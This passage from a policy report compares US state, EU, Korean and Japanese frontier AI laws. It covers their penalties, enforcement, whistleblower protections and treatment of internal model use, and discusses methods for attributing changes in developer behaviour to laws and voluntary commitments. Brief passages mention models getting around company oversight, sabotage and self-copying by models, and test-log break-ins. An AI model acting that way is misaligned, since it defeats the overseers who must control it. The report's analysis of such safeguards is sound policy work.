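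A low, fixed maximum penalty is weak against a large company. A penalty is stronger if it grows with the company's revenue or comes with a power to stop the conduct. The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's limit. The EU maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market.

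### 7. Does the enforcer have staff, money and rulemaking power?

SB 53 does not charge developers fees to fund enforcement. It lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules for only one purpose, to accept equivalent federal reporting standards in place of the state's own. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines an August 2025 draft that had a section letting the Attorney General update the regulations, which the final act lacks.

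As written, New York's law is much stronger. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, charges large developers for its costs and lets it write rules, including new reporting requirements. But the office still has to be staffed. It got its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17. The power to write rules can also weaken a law, since a later official may use it to interpret a duty narrowly.

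### Laws with no fines, or none yet

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It includes safety requirements for frontier models, but Eichen, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, finds that the law gives little detail about the scope of its obligations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) for companies that fail to tell users about AI, fail to appoint a local representative, refuse an inspection or disobey a corrective order. Breaking the frontier safety requirements is not on that list, so the Ministry of Science and ICT could apparently fine a company for it only if the company disobeyed a corrective order. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which could cost a company far more than the fine.

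The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that helps exporters, reports that the ministry is in a grace period of at least one year, during which it will defer investigations and fines except in exceptional cases. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, adds that the period covers corrective orders too. Because the grace period covers investigations as well as fines, officials will also postpone most of their evidence collection.

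Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, imposes no fines. It requires companies to cooperate with government AI policy, and lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance. If the act changes what developers do, it will do so through its expressive effect or through companies' desire for good relations with the ministries.

### The answers side by side

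| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed or used in New York | Same thresholds | Providers offering models in the EU; extra safety duties above 10^25 operations | AI businesses, with separate rules for frontier models | AI businesses generally |
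| Beyond current practice? | Slightly | Slightly | Yes, the yearly audit | Partly; providers must reduce serious risks as well as describe them | Partly | Hardly |
| Can a breach be defined? | Yes for filings; depends on the framework's wording for safety | Similar, but the framework must be detailed | As in California, plus a missed audit | Yes for a refused request; harder for poor safeguards | Yes for notices and orders; unclear for frontier safety | No |
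| Who can find out? | State officials, from company reports and staff tips | State office, from company reports | Outside auditor, plus company reports | AI Office, by requesting information and testing models | Ministry, by inspection (mostly deferred) | Government, if companies cooperate |
| Who may act? | Attorney General; some employees over retaliation | Attorney General; the office for registration failures | Attorney General; the state agency for registration failures | European Commission | Ministry | Government can only advise |
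| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million; market restrictions | About $21,000; suspension of a service | None |
| Staff, money, rules | No fee; almost no rulemaking power | Developer fees; broad rulemaking power; few staff so far | Developer fees; no general rulemaking power | Commission staff; can issue guidelines and approve industry codes | Grace period of at least a year | No penalties to apply |

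One very weak answer can cancel several strong ones, because a company faces a penalty only if someone can define the breach, discover it and act on it. For example, a fine of 3% of turnover does little to deter conduct that no official can detect. Scoring each answer and adding up the scores would therefore be a mistake.

### Writing a framework and then following it

All three state laws mainly require a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside testers. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the laws set no minimum standard for the framework.

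Suppose one developer promises in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain biological weapons test until an outside laboratory has approved its safeguards. A second promises only "appropriate safeguards informed by testing". Both then release models that failed the test, with the same weak safeguards and no outside approval. The first could owe $1 million for breaking its framework, but the second has probably not broken its own. This gives the first developer's lawyers good reason to suggest the second's vaguer wording at the next annual review.

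Several provisions limit a company's freedom to write an empty framework or weaken it later. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how the company "approaches" them. In all three states, an Attorney General could argue that an empty framework doesn't comply. A company must also publish and justify any material change, which gives critics a stated reason to challenge. But because it has 30 days to do so, it may be able to loosen a rule, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

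Illinois's audits could encourage or discourage weak commitments. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether companies comply with their own standards. This makes broken promises easier to discover, which gives companies another reason to promise little. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A company with a vague framework may therefore still face embarrassing findings.

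The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. The speed of change is a good reason to keep particular test scores out of a statute, but a weaker reason to deny a regulator the power to reject an empty framework, since companies would still choose what their frameworks contain.

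### What employees may report

Officials can't watch a developer's internal tests, so they may depend on employees to tell them when a company has ignored its framework. SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

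An employee who suffers retaliation can enforce the protection by suing, and can ask for an immediate court order and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

SB 53's narrow definition of "covered employee" weakens its whistleblower protections. It probably excludes an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents and, on the plain meaning of "employee", an outside contractor. The engineer can still report a breach of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. But that law protects reports of illegal conduct, and SB 53 makes little dangerous conduct illegal, so it may not help an engineer who reports a serious danger that breaks no rule and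 no promise in the developer's framework. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both include an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's versions as going beyond California's law. Illinois does add its emergency management agency to the list of bodies that covered employees may contact. California's remedies are stronger because SB 315's own whistleblower section has no equivalent of SB 53's rules on attorney's fees and burden of proof. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there must rely on other laws.

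### Models used only inside a company

Companies use their most capable models internally before release, sometimes for months. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Such models may have access to the company's code, security systems and training equipment, and employees may use versions without the usual safety filters.

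SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. But the developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it "deploys" the model, which both laws define as making it available to a third party, so the public may learn nothing about a model used only inside the company.

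Large developers must normally send the state a confidential risk summary every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York it needs the state office's agreement. Both laws require a summary of "any assessment", so how thorough the assessments are depends largely on the company's framework.

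The EU's position is less clear. Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing and using their models, but doesn't specify whether purely internal use counts. The EU's code of practice, a detailed guide to complying with the act, defines "use" to include use by the company itself and requires protection against sabotage or self-copying by models. It also calls for companies to tell the AI Office how they use a model to develop other models. The code applies only to companies that sign it, but the rest must still show that they comply with the act. If the Commission decides that the act also covers internal use, the EU rule will be the strongest of the three, because it requires companies to reduce the risk and lets the AI Office ask questions.

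### Whether the fine is large enough to deter

The following sum is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model early, in breach of its duties. If it cares only about money, a fine will deter it when

chance of being fined × size of the fine > gain from the breach.

A maximum fine of $1 million is 2% of the $50 million gain from early release, so it can't deter the release by itself, even if punishment is certain. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, which deters early release once the chance of paying it passes about 8% (50/600).

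That 8% is based on the company paying the maximum fine. If a regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the breach, a 40% chance of bringing a case if it does, and an 80% chance of winning, the company has a 16% chance of being fined (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8). If the typical fine is half the maximum, or $300 million, the expected cost is $48 million, and early release is still slightly profitable.

The size of the company matters too. For a company with a turnover of $1 billion, a 3% fine would be $30 million, too little to deter a breach worth $50 million even if the fine were certain.

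The state fines would also grow if a court treated one early release as many separate violations. Under SB 53, it would take more than 50 violations at $1 million each to outweigh the gain. Under the New York and Illinois scale, 18 would be enough if a court applied the higher limit from the second violation on, because one at $1 million and 17 at $3 million come to $52 million. None of the three laws specifies how to count violations when a company breaks its framework for weeks.

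A small fine can deter a breach that saves a company little money. If a company would save only $200,000 by failing to prepare a required document, a $1 million fine deters it once the chance of paying passes 20%. SB 53's penalties may therefore be high enough to get documents published, yet far too low to affect the timing of a valuable release. The gain in this calculation is the difference between what the company would earn by breaking the rule and by complying with it, which may be only a few weeks of sales. The most common error is to use the model's whole value instead.

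### What the sum leaves out

A public lawsuit over safety could hurt a developer more than the fine if customers, investors or skilled employees leave. This damage is hard to estimate and depends on whether outsiders understand the breach. An accusation that a company skipped a promised test is easier to follow than a dispute over the word "appropriate".

Courts can also order a company to stop. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, but the act leaves remedies under other laws in place. California's unfair-competition law lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against unlawful business practices, and a court might apply it to a breach of SB 53. An order delaying a release would directly remove what a developer hoped to gain by releasing early.

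Private suits may add to the cost even in New York and Illinois, whose acts bar only private claims over violations of the acts themselves. A person injured by a model could still sue under ordinary negligence law and might use the company's framework as evidence of the precautions it thought necessary. This gives companies one more reason to write their frameworks cautiously.

Losing access to a market could outweigh all of these. If the company with a $20 billion turnover earned a quarter of it in the EU, a three-month ban there would cost it $1.25 billion in sales, about twice the maximum fine. Regulators may hesitate to impose a ban because customers would lose the model too. New York has a requirement that resembles a license: large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs. The specific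 penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

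## How to measure a change in developer behavior and attribute it to a law

The text of a law shows what it could make a developer do, but to find out what it changed, an evaluator has to measure the developer's conduct before and after the law and estimate how that conduct would have changed without it. That estimate always involves some guesswork, because nobody can observe the same company in a world where the law didn't pass.

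### What to observe

An evaluator can look for a response to the law in the documents a company writes, the procedures its staff follow, and what happens as a result.

| | Examples | Who can see it | How easily a company can stage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety frameworks, reports on new models | Anyone, once the company publishes them | Easily, by rewriting the framework and leaving the tests alone |
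| Procedures | Tests run, safety staff hired, releases delayed | Employees, and any auditor or regulator with access | With some effort, for example by running a test too late to affect the release |
| Outcomes | Safety incidents, break-ins, stolen models | The company and the victims, if they notice | With difficulty, but a company can hide or overlook a bad outcome |

Documents are the easiest evidence to get, and for some duties they are enough. If a law only requires a company to publish a framework, anyone can check whether it has. For other duties, the document's claims still need to be checked. Kesler, Skiera and colleagues (2024), in *Existence, Antecedents and Consequences of Non-Compliance in Mobile App Markets*, made such a check for phone apps by comparing what the apps disclosed about passing on device IDs with what they did. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for an AI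 developer's internal tests.

Outside researchers can see only the parts of companies' safety procedures that the companies choose to describe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that four of 13 AI companies tested their main model for risks before release and published the results with it. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. These figures count disclosures, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing gets the same score as one that doesn't test. Release delays are also hard to measure, because companies usually don't publish the planned release date.

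Outcomes matter most, but serious incidents are rare. A developer that has one every two years on average, at random times, would have none in about 61% of years. If a law halved the rate, that would rise to 78%. A single year without a serious incident is therefore very weak evidence that the law worked.

Incident counts also depend on how hard a company looks. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, Anthropic searched its old test logs and found three break-ins it had missed. A law that forced every developer to search its logs could raise the number of known incidents while making the models safer. An evaluator should record how many logs each company searched as well as how many incidents it found.

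### Why a transparency index can move without a law

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have repeated over several years. "Foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose AI model". The researchers, many of them at Stanford University, ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company discloses and give it a point for each yes.

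| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Questions | The original 100 | The same 100 | 100, of which 9 were unchanged |
| Source of information | Researchers searched public sources | Companies submitted reports | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other 6 |

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Changes in the index's method could explain much of the rise in average scores before those duties began and the fall afterward, so the dates and averages alone don't show that companies became more open and then more secretive.

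*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same questions but asked companies to answer them directly. Each company supplied previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one, though each was scored on the same model as the year before. The companies did disclose more, but they did so because the index's researchers asked them to, and no law required it.

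Of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and 36 were revised versions of old ones, often with a higher standard. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore lose points without withdrawing any information. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* gives this warning when it reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced from the start that later editions would adjust the questions as the technology and policy changed. These changes keep the index relevant but make it harder to use for measuring trends.

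The scores also depend on how much effort goes into them. In 2025, companies could respond to their first scores, and their responses raised the average by almost 10 points. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search alongside the human researchers. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 questions per company and missed information on eight. A law's effect could easily be smaller than these differences.

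Some of the decline in 2025 was real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its 2024 model, but not its 2025 model. Comparing single items like this avoids most of the problems with the averages. To measure a trend, an evaluator could use only the nine unchanged questions and the seven companies that submitted reports in both years, but that leaves just 63 pairs of answers.

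Comparing companies within one edition doesn't isolate the effect of a voluntary code, because the more open companies may be more willing to sign. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored 11.2 points higher than those that didn't. But Wan and colleagues believe the code had little effect on these scores, because the EU published it while they were already collecting data. The gap also shrinks to about 4 points without IBM, a signatory that scored 95.

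### The effect of a law and its ambition

Three quantities describe what a law achieved:

effect = observed conduct − counterfactual

ambition = conduct the law demands − counterfactual

share of ambition met = effect ÷ ambition

Suppose researchers score developers' safety testing from 0 to 100, and a new law requires the largest developers to reach 80. Two years later, the average score of the covered companies has risen from 60 to 75. Over the same period, the average for comparable companies not covered by the law has risen from 50 to 62.

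The covered companies gained 15 points, but the uncovered companies gained 12 without the law. If the covered companies would also have gained 12 without it, their counterfactual score is 72. The law's effect is then 3 points (75 − 72) and its ambition was 8 (80 − 72), so it met 37.5% of its ambition. If we used the old score of 60 as the baseline, we would credit the law with all 15 points out of the required 20, or 75%.

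Brinks and colleagues, whose work on weak laws in Latin America uses the same idea, write the effect as S = io − po, where io is the outcome under the rule and po, the "preinstitutional outcome", is what would happen without it. The outcome the rule aims for is io′, so the rule's ambition is io′ − po. Despite its name, the preinstitutional outcome doesn't have to come before the rule. In the example it is 72, a score that the covered companies never had.

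Brinks and colleagues also consider dividing the effect by the ambition, but generally prefer the effect alone because the ratio favors laws that require little. A law that required a score of 73 and achieved it would have met 100% of its ambition while adding one point, whereas the law in the example added three points but met only 37.5% of its ambition. An evaluator should report both figures, since a low ratio can still show that companies are ignoring much of an ambitious law.

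The number of fines can't replace either figure, because a regulator could punish every breach of a law and still change very little if offenders can afford the fines. Brinks and colleagues give the example of a French law of 2000 that fined political parties for not running equal numbers of men and women. Larger parties could afford the fine, and some chose to pay it.

### Ways to estimate the counterfactual

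The simplest method is a before-and-after series, which uses a company's own past behavior to predict what it would have done without the law. It assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else important changed at the same time. The evaluator needs several earlier measurements, because one can't show a trend. If the covered companies in the example had been gaining 6 points a year before the law, they would have gone from 60 to 72 in two years on that trend alone.

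Difference-in-differences, the method used in the worked example, uses companies the law doesn't cover to estimate what would have changed anyway. Covered and uncovered companies may start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have changed by the same amount without the law. An evaluator can partly test this assumption by checking whether the two groups changed in parallel in the years before the law.

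The estimate also depends on whether we assume that, without the law, both groups would have risen by the same number of points or by the same percentage. The uncovered companies' score rose by 12 points, or 24%. If the covered companies' score would also have risen by 24% without the law, it would have reached 74.4, and the law's effect is only 0.6 points. We can't tell from the scores alone which assumption is right.

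Bommasani and colleagues describe a comparison of this kind from outside AI law. In a project that began in 2017, researchers found that face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, a second audit found that all three companies had narrowed these gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as those the first audit had found. This suggests that the audit caused the improvement. But nobody had measured the Amazon and Kairos systems the year before, so the comparison lacks one of the four numbers that difference-in-differences needs.

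An evaluator could also compare developers just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold with developers just below it, assuming they are otherwise alike. The result would show how the extra duties on large developers affect companies near the threshold, but it might not hold for much larger ones. There may be too few companies near the threshold to compare. Once New York's law takes effect with the same threshold, the comparison will measure the combined effect of both laws.

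This method also assumes that companies can't choose which side of the threshold they fall on. A developer might be able to avoid SB 53 by stopping its training just short of 10^26 operations. A cluster of models just below that number would make the comparison unreliable, but it would also be evidence that the law had changed what developers do.

### Comparing documents and tracing decisions

With few companies to compare, an evaluator can learn more by studying each one closely. One way is to compare dated versions of its documents:

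1. Save every version of the company's framework with its date, because the company may replace the old one on its website.
2. List each promise that became stronger, weaker or only differently worded.
3. Have two people classify the changes separately, without knowing which version is newer. Wan and colleagues' scorers agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 first judgments, which is a useful benchmark.
4. Compare the dates of the changes with the dates on which the bill's text became public, the legislature passed it and it took effect.

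This method assumes that a law caused any change that matches its wording and timing. Wan and colleagues point out that Google's framework now mentions harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the EU's code. The match suggests that the code influenced the framework, but Google could have had other reasons to add the risk, and listing it doesn't show that anyone tests for it. A precise promise that matches an unusual requirement of the law, made soon after lawmakers publish it, would be stronger evidence. If the developer made the same promise before the bill appeared, the law probably wasn't the cause.

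With tracing, researchers go further and try to find out why particular people made a particular decision. The evidence may come from employee interviews, court filings, or internal emails. The best evidence would be an email in which a manager postpones a release because a legally required test is unfinished and says that the model would otherwise have shipped that week. This would show directly what would have happened without the requirement, though only for one release.

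Bommasani and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to determine why a company changed its behavior, but they cite a successful attempt. In a 2022 study, Kogen examined an index that ranked 26 technology companies on free expression and privacy. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 of the companies and from 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced the companies.

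Tracing can mislead if witnesses are dishonest or the surviving documents are atypical. A company lobbying against a law may exaggerate how much it had to change, while one that wants to look responsible may say it was already doing everything the law requires. Documents from a lawsuit may be atypical because they are the ones the two sides asked for and found useful. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to records made before anyone had a reason to argue about the law, and should look for evidence that the company decided on the change before the bill existed.

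### Two studies of the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies use personal data. The EU passed it in April 2016, and it took effect on May 25, 2018. Economists have studied it in much more detail than any AI law, and two of their studies show what is needed to attribute a change in behavior to a law.

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) studied the GDPR's effects using difference-in-differences on seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider. They found that EU firms reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to comparable US firms. They estimated that the GDPR acted like a 22% increase in the cost of data but raised firms' total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

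This design uses records of how firms used data, whatever their privacy policies said, and it uses American firms to estimate how cloud use would have changed without the law. But some American firms also handle Europeans' data and had to obey the GDPR, so the study understates the effect if those firms cut their storage too. It overstates the effect if European firms moved data to another provider rather than storing less.

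NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements* describes a chart from the study in which the estimated change grows gradually, reaching about −35% seven quarters after the GDPR. An evaluator who stopped measuring after the first few months would have seen only a small part of the change.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps leaving the store rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. About a third of all available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

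The researchers' method of counting new apps often took several months to detect one, so counts for the most recent quarters would have been too low even without the GDPR. To avoid this, they compared apps from different quarters after the same length of time. AI incidents need to be counted the same way, because some become public long after they happen and a simple count will make the latest months look safer than they were.

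Janßen and colleagues had no proper control group, because the GDPR covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is. They tried comparing developers by country and found that 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store in the year after the law took effect. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The researchers attribute the similarity to the law's worldwide reach, but the rates could also be similar if the apps had left for some other reason that affected every country.

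Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, propose such a reason. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would soon have to meet newer technical standards, and it then removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. Daily figures show that 116,654 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. There was no similar drop in Apple's store, which had always removed old apps. Kollnig and Binns conclude that the study mostly measured Google's clean-up.

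Janßen and colleagues do have evidence that the law caused some of the departures. Among apps that asked for sensitive information, 29.7% left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. But Google had also been threatening to remove apps that asked for such information without a privacy policy, so either the threat or the law could explain the difference. Their survey of 650 German developers is more direct evidence, because one in seven said they had withdrawn an app over the law's requirements and costs. The law therefore had some effect on departures, but it is doubtful that it drove out a third of all apps.

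The finding about new apps is stronger. By late 2018, the number of new apps had fallen by about half in both Apple's and Google's stores. Google's clean-up can't explain the fall in Apple's store, but a cause common to both stores, such as a crowded market, could account for part of the decline.

Janßen and colleagues also measured privacy, using the share of new apps that requested sensitive permissions. That share was 6.5 percentage points lower after the GDPR, but it had already been falling. Once the researchers allowed for that trend, the drop was 2.3 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the law's effect look nearly three times as large.

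### When there are only a few companies

Janßen and colleagues could study millions of apps, but an AI law may cover only a handful of developers. A permutation test shows how much such a small number limits the statistical evidence.

Suppose a law covers three companies but not three others, and the covered companies improve more on average. The test measures how often a difference at least that large would appear if the law had no effect and the "covered" labels were arbitrary. There are 20 ways to assign the "covered" label to three of the six companies. The evaluator calculates the difference for each, and the p-value is the share of the 20 differences that are at least as large as the real one.

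If the covered companies gained 14, 15 and 16 points and the others gained 11, 12 and 13, the real grouping gives the largest difference of the 20 possible groupings, so the p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. With six companies split three and three, it can't be lower, even if the covered companies had each gained 80 points. Researchers often treat 0.05 as the borderline for a convincing result. If they also count equally large differences in the opposite direction, the lowest possible value is 2 in 20, or 0.10.

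The result is weaker if even one uncovered company gains more than a covered one. Suppose the covered companies gained 12, 16 and 17 points and the others gained 10, 11 and 15. The averages are the same as before, but two of the 20 groupings give a difference at least as large as the real one, so the p-value doubles to 0.10. With five companies on each side, there are 252 groupings, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.004.

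Measuring the six companies every month would add data but not solve the problem, because the law would still cover only three companies, and a new chief executive at one of them could affect every later measurement there. The companies also influence one another and face similar pressures. In the 2025 index, OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions, so they are not fully independent cases. The test also assumes the labels were assigned at random, but legislators usually choose to cover the largest companies.

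An evaluator can learn more from a small number of companies by predicting exactly what a law should change. A law about catastrophic risks should affect what a developer publishes about biological weapons more than what it publishes about energy use. If both kinds of disclosure improve equally, the cause is probably something broader, such as a new communications team. Because this method compares disclosures within each company, differences between large and small companies matter less.

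### What can distort the estimate

The next table shows how the apparent effect of the law that required a score of 80 depends on what else was happening. The covered companies' final score is 75 in every row.

| Assumption | Counterfactual | Effect | Ambition | Share met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups would have gained 12 points | 72 | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |
| Covered companies had already gained 5 points because they expected the law | 67 | 8 | 13 | 62% |
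| Another law added 2 points, for covered companies only | 74 | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| The law also caused 4 of the uncovered companies' 12 points | 68 | 7 | 12 | 58% |

**Anticipation.** Companies may change their behavior before a law takes effect, which raises the starting score and makes the law's effect look too small. Janßen and colleagues expected this for new apps but not for existing ones, because a developer deciding whether to build an app considers its future costs, while the owner of an existing app can keep earning money until the deadline. As expected, the number of new apps began falling before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. AI developers might likewise hire staff or draft a framework early but put off a costly test until the law requires it.

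The remedy is to start measuring before companies expected the law. To find out when developers became aware of the GDPR, Janßen and colleagues tracked Google searches, edits to its Wikipedia article and posts on developer forums. But an earlier starting point leaves more time for unrelated events to affect the result.

**Overlapping laws.** Large developers may have to obey laws in California, New York and the EU, while smaller ones are exempt from most of them. Comparing the two groups then measures the combined effect of all the laws. An evaluator can try to separate the laws' effects by looking for a duty that only one law contains, or for a change that follows one law's start date and not the others'. Private rules can also overlap with a law, as Google's clean-up did with the GDPR. If the evidence can't separate the causes, the evaluator should report one combined effect rather than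 guess how much each cause contributed.

A law can also change companies it doesn't cover, an effect called **spillover**. These companies may copy the new practice, expect the law to reach them soon, or sell to customers who now demand it. Difference-in-differences subtracts their improvement as if it would have happened without the law, so a law appears less effective the more widely it spreads good practice. An evaluator can check whether companies with little reason to respond, such as those that don't sell in the law's territory, changed less. Such companies can be hard to find, as the GDPR shows.

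**Statutes that codify existing practice.** If the example law had required a score of 70, its ambition would have been −2, because the covered companies were on course for 72 anyway. The share of ambition met would be meaningless, so the evaluator should report only that the law required nothing new on average. Brinks and colleagues call such rules insignificant. In 2014, for example, Alabama's voters approved a measure aimed mainly at keeping Islamic law out of the state. Compliance has been perfect, but the measure did not cause it, because there was almost no chance of anyone adopting Islamic law there.

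An average can hide a company that the law affects. Suppose that without the law, the three covered companies would have scored 90, 80 and 46, which also averages 72. If the law requires a score of 80, the first two companies don't need to improve, but the third needs to gain 34 points. Evaluators should calculate the ambition separately for each company before taking an average.

The effect formula also works for a law that only prevents backsliding. Suppose the covered companies stay at 60 while the uncovered ones fall from 50 to 40. If the covered companies would also have fallen 10 points without the law, their counterfactual is 50 and the law's effect is 10 points, even though their conduct never changed. An evaluator who claims this effect needs evidence that the covered companies were also under pressure to cut back. Brinks and colleagues argue that a rule's strength can't be observed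 until someone has had a reason to break it.

The measured effect of a law can also depend on when the study begins. Brinks and colleagues suggest that seat belt laws have worked so well in some places that people might keep buckling up for a while if the laws disappeared. A study that began today could find that such a law has almost no effect, while one that began before the law passed might find a large effect.

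## Whether voluntary commitments changed what developers do

Companies face no legal penalty for breaking voluntary commitments, so these commitments depend on a company's fear of embarrassment, or of a law that might follow if it did nothing. AI companies made their two most prominent sets of promises to the White House in 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments in 2024. Researchers have checked how many of these promises companies kept, but it is much harder to show that companies would have acted differently without them.

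### What companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The table condenses the commitments as published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| Promise | What it left open |
|---|---|
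| Have staff and outsiders probe models for dangers, such as help with biological weapons ("red-teaming") | How the results would affect the decision to release a model |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | What to share, and how often |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run a copy of the model | Which security standard to meet |
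| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Which flaws the rewards must cover |
| Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images | AI-generated text |
| Publish reports on major new models | How much to reveal about dangerous capabilities |
| Prioritize research on bias, privacy and other risks to society | How much research is enough |
| Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | What to do beyond normal business |

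Ee and O'Brien pointed out several of these gaps soon after the announcement, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. They also noticed that the companies had set no rule for when to let the public download a model's weights. Meta already allowed this for some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were more reluctant.

The first seven companies' promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model then available. A company could release a new model at GPT-4's level without red-teaming it and without breaking its promises. The September signatories' promises were broader and covered any model more powerful than the company's own best at the time. All the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House set up no way to monitor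 compliance.

At the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed the companies to setting thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body could reject them. Companies could also change their approach if they publicly explained why.

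### How companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the eight commitments. The promise on risks to society, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers each answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by December 31, 2024. They initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

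The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

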